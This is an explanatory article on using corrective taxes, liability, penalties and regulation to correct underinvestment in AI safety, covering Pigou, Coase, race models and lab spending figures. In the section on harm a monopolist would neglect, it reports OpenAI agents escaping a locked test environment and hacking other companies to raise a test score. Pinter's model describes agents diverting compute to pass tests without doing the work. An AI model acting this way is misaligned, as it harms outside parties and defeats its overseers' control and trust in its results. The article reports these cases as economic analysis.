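# Taxes and penalties as a remedy for underinvestment in AI safety

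## Externalities, corrective taxes and AI safety spending

Taxes and penalties for unsafe AI would charge the companies that build advanced AI for the harm, or risk of harm, that their systems impose on other people. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. Each decides how much to spend on making its models more powerful (capability spending) and how much on making them less likely to cause harm (safety spending). If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, while the developer keeps its fees. Economists have a standard explanation for why a firm in that position does too little to prevent harm, and a standard remedy, developed long before AI for problems such as factory smoke.

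### Externalities and Pigou's tax

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the English economist Arthur Pigou wrote that a person who provides a paid service to another may incidentally help or harm other people, and that nobody can make those people pay for the benefit or get them compensated for the harm. For example, factory smoke dirties the neighbours' laundry, and rabbits from one man's game preserve overrun the next man's land. Changing the contract between buyer and seller does not help, because the injured people never signed it. Pigou wanted the state to discourage harmful investments with taxes and encourage helpful ones with "bounties", or subsidies, and pointed to the special taxes that nearly all countries put on alcohol. He thought the government might also need direct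 control in complicated cases such as town planning. Economists now call the corrective charge a Pigouvian tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a paper on automation, defines it as "a per-unit charge set equal to the marginal external cost", where "marginal" refers to the cost of one more unit.

Suppose a developer can release up to five AI products in a year. It releases the best ideas first, so the first product brings in $10 million and each later one brings in $2 million less than the one before. Each product costs the developer $3 million to build and run, and does $2 million of harm to outsiders. The figures below are in millions of dollars.

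| Products released | Benefit of the last one | Private cost of the last one | External cost of the last one | Firm's total profit, untaxed | Total gain, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 5 |

Left alone, the firm releases four products, because the fourth earns $4 million and costs the firm only $3 million. But the fourth costs everyone, including the firm, a total of $5 million. The social optimum is three products, the number that maximises total benefit minus total cost to everyone.

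Now the government charges $2 million per product. The firm's cost per product rises to $5 million, and it stops at three. Its after-tax profit equals the last column in every row, so the firm's best choice is also the best for society. In general, an untaxed firm expands until marginal benefit equals marginal private cost, while the social optimum is where marginal benefit equals marginal private cost plus marginal external cost. A tax equal to the marginal external cost at that optimum closes the gap. Some harm remains because each of the three products is worth more than its full cost. Together they do $6 million of damage, and the government collects $6 million in tax.

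The tax rate does not have to be exact. In this example, any charge between $1 million and $3 million leads to three products. A charge of $4 million stops the firm at two, and the total gain drops to $8 million, which is no better than with no tax. *The AI Layoff Trap* makes the point more generally. In its model, the loss grows with the square of the gap between private and social cost, so even a roughly set tax removes much of the loss. Such a tax may help less where nobody knows the size of the harm to within a factor of ten.

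So far, the firm could only release fewer products. Suppose it can also spend $1 million per product on testing and security, which cuts the harm to outsiders from $2 million to $0.5 million. This spending is worthwhile for society, since at three products it raises the total gain from $9 million to $10.5 million. An untaxed firm has no financial reason to spend the money, because it would get nothing back. Pigou included smoke prevention in his list of investments that firms neglect because the benefit goes to other people. If the tax tracks the harm, spending the $1 million saves the firm $1.5 million in tax, so it does. If the tax is a flat $2 million per product regardless of safety, the firm again has no reason to spend it. Whether a tax leads to more safety or only to fewer products therefore depends on the tax base, the measurable thing that the government taxes.

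AI risk fits this framework imperfectly. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) examine harms ranging from higher electricity bills near data centres to catastrophe. They argue that developers capture the gains from the most advanced models, while improbable but very large risks fall on society at large and on future generations. The legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), similarly argue that AI companies keep the rewards while "socializing the gravest tail risks". Developers do bear some of the harm, since they can lose customers or be sued, and only the remainder is external. That remainder is hard to quantify, and Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of an AI catastrophe as inherently speculative.

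### Coase's objection

When a factory's smoke harmed its neighbours, the usual remedies were to make the owner liable for the damage, tax the smoke, or ban the factory from residential districts. The economist Ronald Coase doubted that any of these was needed. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), he argued that all of them could lead to bad results, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory, and the two harms have to be compared. He also argued that if the two sides can bargain without cost, they will work out for themselves which harm is worse.

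Coase's example is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6 worth, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law leaves the farmer unprotected, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer removed, and the cattle-raiser gives up that money if he keeps it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so the law affects who ends up richer but not the size of the herd. Sometimes the cheapest solution is to protect the victim's property. Four steers, for example, would destroy $10 worth of crops, while a fence costs $9.

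The point about the fence also applies to AI. Hospitals and power companies can secure their own networks, in some cases more cheaply than a developer can make a model useless to attackers, and a tax designed without considering this would target the wrong party.

This kind of bargaining does not carry over to advanced AI, for reasons that Coase himself gave. People who want a bargain have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps it. When smoke drifts over a whole city, these transaction costs can exceed the gains from a bargain, and Coase accepted that government regulation may then do better. The problem is much worse for advanced AI, because the potential victims number in the millions, some are not yet born, and few could say which company's model is going to hurt them. Anyone who paid a developer for more safety would also be protecting everyone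 else, so each person does best by letting others pay. Those who did pay could not tell whether the developer had done the work.

Coase argued that public administration is costly and fallible, and that doing nothing is always an option. A tax on AI risk is therefore justified only if its benefits exceed the cost of running it.

### What counts as safety spending

Testing is the most familiar kind of AI safety work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as drawing out a system's dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and then assessing the system's tendency to use them. Alignment research tries to make systems pursue the aims people intend. Security work protects models against theft and tampering, and monitoring is meant to detect misuse and malfunction once customers have access.

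Delay may be the largest cost of AI safety, although it is not a direct expense. A company that delays a model forgoes revenue and may lose ground to competitors. OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did poorly in safety evaluations, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A month later, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

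The boundary of safety spending is much less clear. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, tried to define it in *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), which proposes a 25 percent tax credit. The eight qualifying areas include alignment, security and fail-safe mechanisms, but also data privacy, bias and fairness, and "Human-AI Collaboration". A company could claim much of its ordinary product design under that last heading. Researchers also disagree on what the terms mean. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) criticizes inconsistent usage and notes that the *International AI Safety Report* extends "safety" to cover deliberate misuse by criminals.

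A deeper problem is that the same work often makes a model both safer and better. A system that follows instructions reliably has fewer accidents, and customers will pay more for it. To measure this overlap, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined a dozen tests of general ability into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely popular safety tests followed that score. MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that researchers used to gauge alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7 percent with capability, while the ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5 percent on average. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as safety progress. The models are now old, and pleasing users is a narrow notion of alignment.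 The paper also cites techniques that made models more robust without making them more capable in general, so not all safety work is capability work. Safety testing can also advance capabilities, since a better method for drawing out a dangerous ability is useful to someone who wants that ability.

Anthropic gave no figure for spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, but it did say that such research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

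A subsidy for safety spending or a tax on capability spending requires official definitions of both, and every company will label its budget to get the subsidy or avoid the tax. A charge on harm needs no such definitions, because the government has to measure the damage but does not have to know which spending would have prevented it.

### The "alignment tax" is not a levy

AI researchers also use the word "tax" for the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safe. They call this an alignment tax, or safety tax, though no government collects it. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry defines it as the additional cost of making AI aligned, relative to unaligned AI. In the worked example above, the $1 million per product for testing and security is an alignment tax, and the $2 million charge is a Pigouvian tax.

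The alignment researcher Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into lost performance, development expense and time to deployment. Technical papers often use the term for lost performance alone. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for instance, defines the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a model that falls from 80 points to 77 has a tax of 3 points. Leike prefers to measure the extra computing power needed, which is closer to a measure of money. If the safer model needs twice as much computing power to give equally good answers, the tax is 100 percent.

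The net cost of safety work can also be negative. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a version of the early language model GPT-3 with extra training to follow instructions, over models of similar size without that training. Human raters even preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger that lacked the training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the research, finds no basis for assuming that safety must make a model less useful. Companies will do this kind of safety work without prompting, so the case for government action rests on the safety work that costs a developer more than it brings in.

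Context does not always show which sense of "safety tax" a writer means. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, by Jensen (2023) and two co-authors, is an economics paper about the price of computing power, but "the Safety Tax" in its subtitle refers to the developer's cost.

A Pigouvian tax is a way of getting developers to pay the alignment tax, because it makes skipping safety work more expensive than doing it. The EA Forum entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing attempts to get the alignment tax paid from attempts to reduce it. Technical work mostly tries to reduce it because, as *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues, developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it is simple to add and barely reduces capability.

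### Four instruments

Governments can push companies to invest more in AI safety in several ways. Suppose a company is about to release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of enabling a cyberattack that would cost outsiders $50 million.

An *ex-post tax* is charged after harm occurs and equals the measured damage. The company pays nothing at release, and $50 million if the attack happens. Liability in court works much the same way, except that the money goes to the victims instead of the government.

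A company pays an *ex-ante tax* before any harm occurs, and the amount depends on the damage the regulator expects. Here the expected damage is one hundredth of $50 million, so the company pays $500,000 at release, whether or not the attack later takes place. Over many such releases, the two taxes would collect the same amount if the regulator estimates the odds correctly and the companies can pay what they owe.

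A *penalty* is a punishment for breaking a rule. If the law requires an outside test before release and the company skips it, the company owes the penalty whether or not an attack follows. The sum must be large enough to make skipping the test unprofitable, but it need not match any damage. A penalty can also take a form other than a fine. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose recapture, in which the government takes back tax benefits it granted to a developer that turns out to be unsafe.

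*Direct regulation* requires or forbids the conduct itself. The regulator orders the test, and can block the release until the model passes. Penalties usually back these orders, but a company that has paid a fine still has to obey the order, whereas one that has paid a tax may carry on. Critics object that firms will treat a tax as a fee and continue as long as it is profitable, which Faivre and Cen regard as both a weakness and a strength. Paying and carrying on is the right outcome for the first three products in the worked example, but it would be the wrong one for a model that could do more harm than its developer could pay for.

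## Why competing developers spend too little on safety

Developers have two separate reasons to spend too little on safety. First, part of the harm from an unsafe system falls on outsiders, and a company that ignores this harm would do so even without competitors. Second, companies with competitors gain from finishing first, and safety work slows them down. Merging all the developers into one would end the race but would not protect outsiders, and charging developers for harm to outsiders would not remove the reward for finishing first.

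### Harm that even a monopolist would neglect

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI stood to gain from the test, while other companies suffered the break-ins. OpenAI also bore some of the harm, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced it to pause its model training.

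Hugging Face and Modal Labs know who hacked them, but harm is not always so easy to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is hard to trace, arrives late or is spread across many people. One of its examples of harm to outsiders is AI-generated sexual imagery made without the consent of the person shown.

A lone developer will not always take too much risk, because it ignores benefits to other people as well as harms. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, work out when these two errors cancel. In their model, a safe system earns the developer a profit of 1 and gives consumers an extra benefit of C. An unsafe system does total damage of D, of which the developer pays L. The developer's interests match society's only if D/L = 1 +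 C, meaning that the ratio of total damage to the developer's payment equals the ratio of total benefit to its profit.

Suppose a safe system earns its developer 1 in profit and gives consumers a benefit worth 3, while an unsafe one causes an accident that does damage of 40. A developer that has to pay only 4 of the 40 will release an untested system as long as the chance that it is unsafe is below 20 percent. That limit should be about 9 percent if everyone's gains and losses are counted. Making the developer pay 10 lowers its limit to about 9 percent. Making it pay the full 40 lowers the limit to 2.4 percent, so it will hold back some systems that were worth releasing. When the harm is catastrophic, developers are instead likely to release systems that they should hold back, because the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

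### A race between two developers

Now suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 100, such as the profit from dominating a new market. Each chooses a speed, x₁ or x₂, and its probability of winning equals its share of the total speed, X = x₁ + x₂. A developer at speed 30 with a rival at speed 20 wins 60 percent of the time. Each unit of speed costs the developer 1 and does 1 of harm to outsiders, which represents the safety work the developer skipped to go faster. Society values progress at 20 ln X, regardless of who wins. Every doubling of total speed is therefore worth the same amount, about 14, and each further unit is worth less than the one before.

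The first developer chooses x₁ to maximise its expected profit:

100 × x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

One more unit of speed costs the first developer 1 and adds 100 × x₂/X² to its expected winnings, where x₂ is its rival's speed and X is their combined speed. It speeds up until the added winnings equal the added cost. Because the developers are identical, they end up at the same speed, so x₂ is half of X. This gives 50/X = 1, or X = 50. Each developer runs at speed 25, wins half the time and expects a profit of 50 − 25 = 25.

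The socially optimal total speed, X, maximises 20 ln X − 2X, where 20 ln X is the benefit and 2X is the developers' cost of X plus an equal harm to outsiders. An extra unit of speed adds 20/X in benefit and 2 in combined cost and harm. These are equal at X = 10, which is one-fifth of the total speed under competition.

A single developer that kept the whole value of progress would have nobody to race, but it would still ignore the harm to outsiders. It would set 20/X equal to its own cost of 1 and choose X = 20. Ignoring outsiders therefore accounts for 10 of the 40 excess units of speed, and the race accounts for the other 30.

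| Who chooses the speed | Total speed X | Value of progress | Developers' costs | Outside harm | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 10 | 46.1 | 10 | 10 | 26.1 |
| One developer that keeps the full value of progress | 20 | 59.9 | 20 | 20 | 19.9 |
| Two developers racing for the prize | 50 | 78.2 | 50 | 50 | −21.8 |

Only the differences in the last column are meaningful, because its zero point is arbitrary (20 ln X is zero at a speed of 1). The race leaves society 48 worse off than the optimum. Most of this loss arises because a developer's extra speed mainly shifts the prize from its rival to itself, which doesn't benefit society. A penalty that brought the total down to 10 would have to be larger than the outside harm, because it would also have to offset the incentive to win the prize.

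The developers lose from the race too. If both agreed to slow to a speed of 5, each would still win half the time and would expect a profit of 45 instead of 25. But a developer that broke the agreement and raised its speed to about 17 could expect a profit of 60, while its rival's would fall to about 17. In this prisoner's dilemma, each has a reason to cheat whatever the other does, so both end up back at a profit of 25.

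By the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", Axios reported. They urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, because "intense competitive pressure" prevents any company from slowing down alone. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the idea of racing ahead at all costs absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned the same week and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

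These statements are good evidence of how insiders see their incentives, but some of those insiders would benefit from rules that hold back newcomers. Developers also sometimes resist the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models over safety or security concerns in 2026, even though this put them at some disadvantage.

### More rivals, more information, more money

Adding rivals to the example makes the race faster. With n developers, total speed is 100 × (n − 1)/n, so four developers would reach 75 and ten would reach 90. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found a similar effect in an early model of the AI race, and many later papers build on that model. It has no outsiders, so any shortfall in safety comes entirely from the race.

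In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, any disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own when e = 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

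Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. On the other hand, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60 percent risk.

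The race becomes more dangerous when each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. With two teams, and μ and e again equal to 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

Extra rivals lower the chance of disaster in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for much more than risk-taking. Only the weakest teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

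These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for a real industry. The teams in the model also choose only once and cannot react to one another. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that the model leaves out what motivates the players' investment decisions. Their own model uses two countries instead of companies and compares the advantage of being first with the added risk of hurrying. The countries may hurry even when the risk is larger, but an agreement to slow down is then more stable.

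The 2013 model also leaves out money. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in an existential catastrophe, or "doom". When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom.

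In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms than that, it expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off, but it races anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit the firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

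Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing doom whoever builds it, and that to a firm, winning safely is worth 10 and doom is worth −30. The expected value of winning is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2. If a rival wins, the firm gets nothing if AGI is safe and −30 if it causes doom, for an expected value of −9. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone will, it wants to be first. This could explain why some company leaders call for regulation while spending billions to go faster.

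Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom also depends on the critical number of firms. Doom becomes less likely if there are fewer firms than that, because developers can put more into safety as well as speed, and more likely if there are more. A tax that took money from a few leading developers without changing what they gain from speed could therefore delay AGI and still make it more dangerous. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that taxing or restricting resources is not always the answer, and suggested limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. Nobody has established whether today's AI industry is above or below the critical number.

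### Releasing too early

Some of the pressure comes at the end of development, when a developer must decide whether to sell a finished system now or test it longer. Choi and colleagues model this decision with two identical firms and two periods. A firm can test its system during the first period, or sell at once and learn from experience whether the system is safe. If it is safe, the early seller keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. Early sellers have this advantage partly because they collect user data and partly because customers find it hard to switch.

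Suppose the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 10 percent chance that they are unsafe. One period of testing shows whether they are safe. A firm that has the market to itself earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 10 from an unsafe one. Firms that share the market split the profits and losses in proportion to their market shares. Selling an untested system loses money on average, because 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. The table gives each firm's expected profit over the two periods.

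| What the firms do | Early seller keeps 70% of the market | Early seller keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait and test | 0.45 each | 0.45 each |
| One sells at once: profit of the early seller | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| One sells at once: profit of the firm that waits | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Both sell at once | 0.40 each | 0.40 each |

In the 70 percent column, a firm earns more by selling at once whatever its rival does (0.53 against 0.45 if the rival waits, and 0.40 against 0.27 if it does not). Both firms therefore skip the tests and earn less than if they had both waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. In the 60 percent column, a firm prefers to wait if its rival waits and to sell if its rival sells. Either outcome can last, and a firm that merely expects its rival to rush will rush too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

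In cases like this one, where testing is perfect, the firms' choices depend on whether a head start is worth more than the average loss from selling an untested system, here 0.1. The value of a head start is the chance that both systems are safe multiplied by the extra market share (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 in the 70 percent column). If the head start is worth more than the loss, both firms rush. If it is worth less than half the loss, both wait. In between, they may rush for fear of missing out. A head start is only valuable against a rival with a safe product, and a firm whose own system is safe is more likely to face such a rival when the two systems are similar. Many AI products are adaptations of a few underlying models, which makes a race to the bottom more likely.

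Competition can also delay releases. When tests reveal little, the best way for a firm to learn whether its system is dangerous may be to watch a rival sell something similar. Each firm then waits for the other to go first, and they release later than would maximise their joint profit. The delay may not be bad for society, because when the potential damage is very large, society is usually better off if neither firm sells in the first period.

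The example also shows why a charge that would restrain a monopolist can be too small to restrain competitors. A single developer would wait for the test results if an accident would cost it more than 9. When two developers compete and the early seller gets a 70 percent share, both are sure to wait only if an accident would cost more than 12.6. Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability at the level that aligns the firms' joint interests with society's, then dealing with the race separately by shrinking the advantage of moving first or regulating releases directly.

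The model optimistically assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and that the harm then stops. It also omits firms' investment in making their systems safer, and treats safety only as a matter of waiting.

### Catastrophes that would ruin the developers too

A large enough disaster would destroy the developers' own business, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when this is enough to make profit-seeking firms slow down without government action. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum), and can change it at any time. Safety research and institutions improve at a fixed speed. Whenever the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

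If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing no longer makes sense for them, so they advance only as fast as safety does. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, but the firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can.

Firms prefer restraint only when the risk is considerable. Suppose the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20 percent a year, and if both keep pace with safety, by 10 percent. By the model's formula, permanent restraint is then better for the two firms than permanent racing only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 10 percent a year. At 5 percent a year, both would do better by racing,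 even though the disaster might also ruin millions of people with no stake in either company. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about society's losses. The prospect of losing their own profits can therefore stop firms from running a race they would both regret, but it does not make them take account of harm to everyone else.

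*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone. A player deciding when to deploy compares moving now with waiting. The player would suffer the loss from a catastrophe whoever caused it, so the loss cancels out of the comparison and the decision depends on the advantage of being first.

The disagreement is about whether one firm's restraint lowers the total risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it can, because the rival also wants to avoid disaster and may slow down in response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that if one firm can convincingly commit to a safer pace, its competitors should slow down too. If rivals will press on regardless, a firm that holds back loses its chance of winning and does little to make anyone safer.

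Whether firms can respond to one another also explains why the models disagree about transparency. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were safest when they knew nothing about each other's capabilities, but their teams choose only once, so they cannot respond to rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that abandons restraint, provided they notice in time. If a firm can build up a lead in secret before deploying, it gains more from abandoning restraint, which makes restraint harder to sustain. AI companies make repeated decisions and watch each other closely, so the case for transparency looks stronger in AI.

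In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The leading developers evidently see a common interest in restraint, but it is unclear from their statements whether any of them would slow down first.

### Customers who pay for safety

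Developers may also invest in safety because it helps sell their products. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". He has a commercial interest in saying this, but it is consistent with what happened at OpenAI, where customers preferred InstructGPT, which had extra training to follow instructions.

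*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) turns this idea into a formal model. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies, which use it to build products like customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces a fine or a damaged reputation. Agencies therefore have a reason to train the language model further on their own data, or to pay the provider for a safer one. In the basic version of the formal model, the provider bears none of the accident costs, but it can charge more for a language model that causes fewer accidents.

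Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from the others. That business is a gain for the agency but only a transfer within the industry. With five agencies whose services have a similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency gains 2.3 times as much from cutting its own accident costs alone as it would if all five made the same cut. The chance to take business from rivals leads to more safety here because a safer product wins customers, whereas in the two-developer race the chance to take a prize from a rival leads to less.

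In Tsoy's results, stronger competition between the agencies can reduce the total that they and the provider invest in safety. Extra competitors reduce each agency's sales, and therefore the value of avoiding accidents. With five agencies instead of two, each gains about a third less from cutting its accident costs.

The provider may invest too little even by the industry's own standard. A safer model benefits every agency, but the provider recovers only the share of that benefit it can negotiate in fees. The agencies would be willing to pay for more safety as a group, but each bargains separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are providers in this framework, so the encouraging result applies mainly to their customers. The main model also has only one provider, which rules out a race between developers, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks.

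Two months later, *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) examined another way markets might keep AI in check. In the model by Pinter, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. The agents can divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the work. They give weight to both the firm's profit and their score on the unauthorised task.

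Market prices somewhat discourage AI agents from diverting capacity away from useful work. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI work for employees to build on, so they want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to return to it.

However, diversion also raises the probability of a loss that hits the whole economy. That risk reduces the profit agents can expect from useful work but not the value of their test scores, so they divert more. In one numerical example, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity.

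Each investor is too small to affect the probability of the common loss, so each takes it as given when deciding how much AI capacity to install. In the basic model, investors can therefore install too much, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. This result does not always hold. In an example with two industries, more AI capacity in one raises the price of the other industry's product, draws that industry's agents back to useful work and reduces total diversion.

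Pinter also allows owners to pay for checks on their agents, a form of safety spending. If every firm checks more, people are not necessarily better off, because wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the effect. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to checking can help, but an individual firm has too little reason to make it. Pinter asked several leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied little diversion for now. This is weak evidence, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

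Tsoy and Pinter reach different conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about who bears the harm from an accident. In Tsoy's model, an accident hurts the firm whose chatbot caused it, so a firm that buys more safety gets the benefit. In Pinter's model, the loss falls on everyone and its probability depends on what all firms do together, so a firm that invests in prevention gets almost none of the benefit. The models also differ in how much control a buyer of safety has. In Tsoy's model, more safety training reliably leads to fewer accidents, and firms can buy as much of it as they like. In Pinter's basic model, the owner knows that the agent may misuse computing capacity but cannot stop it.

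Each set of assumptions fits some of the harms from AI. A travel agency will notice if its chatbot misleads customers, and can switch to a better one, so a tax on that kind of fault would add little to what the market already does. But the agency loses nothing when a model helps a criminal attack a hospital. If it paid extra for a model that refused to help, the criminal could use another company's model, and the hospital would be no safer.

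## How large the shortfall is

Anthropic has published one of the few figures for how much a leading developer devotes to safety. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work, a ratio of about 16 to 1 between capability and safety research. For research that AI did itself, the safety share was 12 percent, or about 7 to 1.

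### What developers report

Anthropic's count covers alignment research, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). If a project advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the company considers its figures conservative. This choice could matter a great deal. If such mixed projects used 10 percent of the research computing power, counting half of that as safety would raise the safety share to 11 percent and lower the ratio to 8 to 1.

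The dollar value of that share is partly guesswork. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing power for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the July week was typical, safety's 6 percent was about $360 million.

That sum leaves out several costs. The 6 percent does not cover the salaries of safety researchers, and computing and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, The Indian Express reported. It would also miss any filters that screen customers' requests for misuse, because those run alongside the product. The sum also excludes revenue lost to delay. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so losing a tenth of one month's revenue by holding back a model would cost it about $270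 million.

Anthropic also chose the week and did the counting. It plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor such numbers, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Neither of the two 20 percent figures that OpenAI has announced is the share of its resources that now goes to safety. In 2023 it pledged computing power to a new "superalignment" team. ARI describes the pledge as 20 percent of the company's computing budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes it as 20 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. On that reading the amount was fixed, and if OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, the pledge would equal only 2 percent of it. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year. One of its leaders, who resigned,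 wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

The second figure dates from August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its use of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). But Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20 percent applies only to the activity OpenAI monitors. If the company monitored a quarter of its computing, the monitoring would add about 5 percent to its total use.

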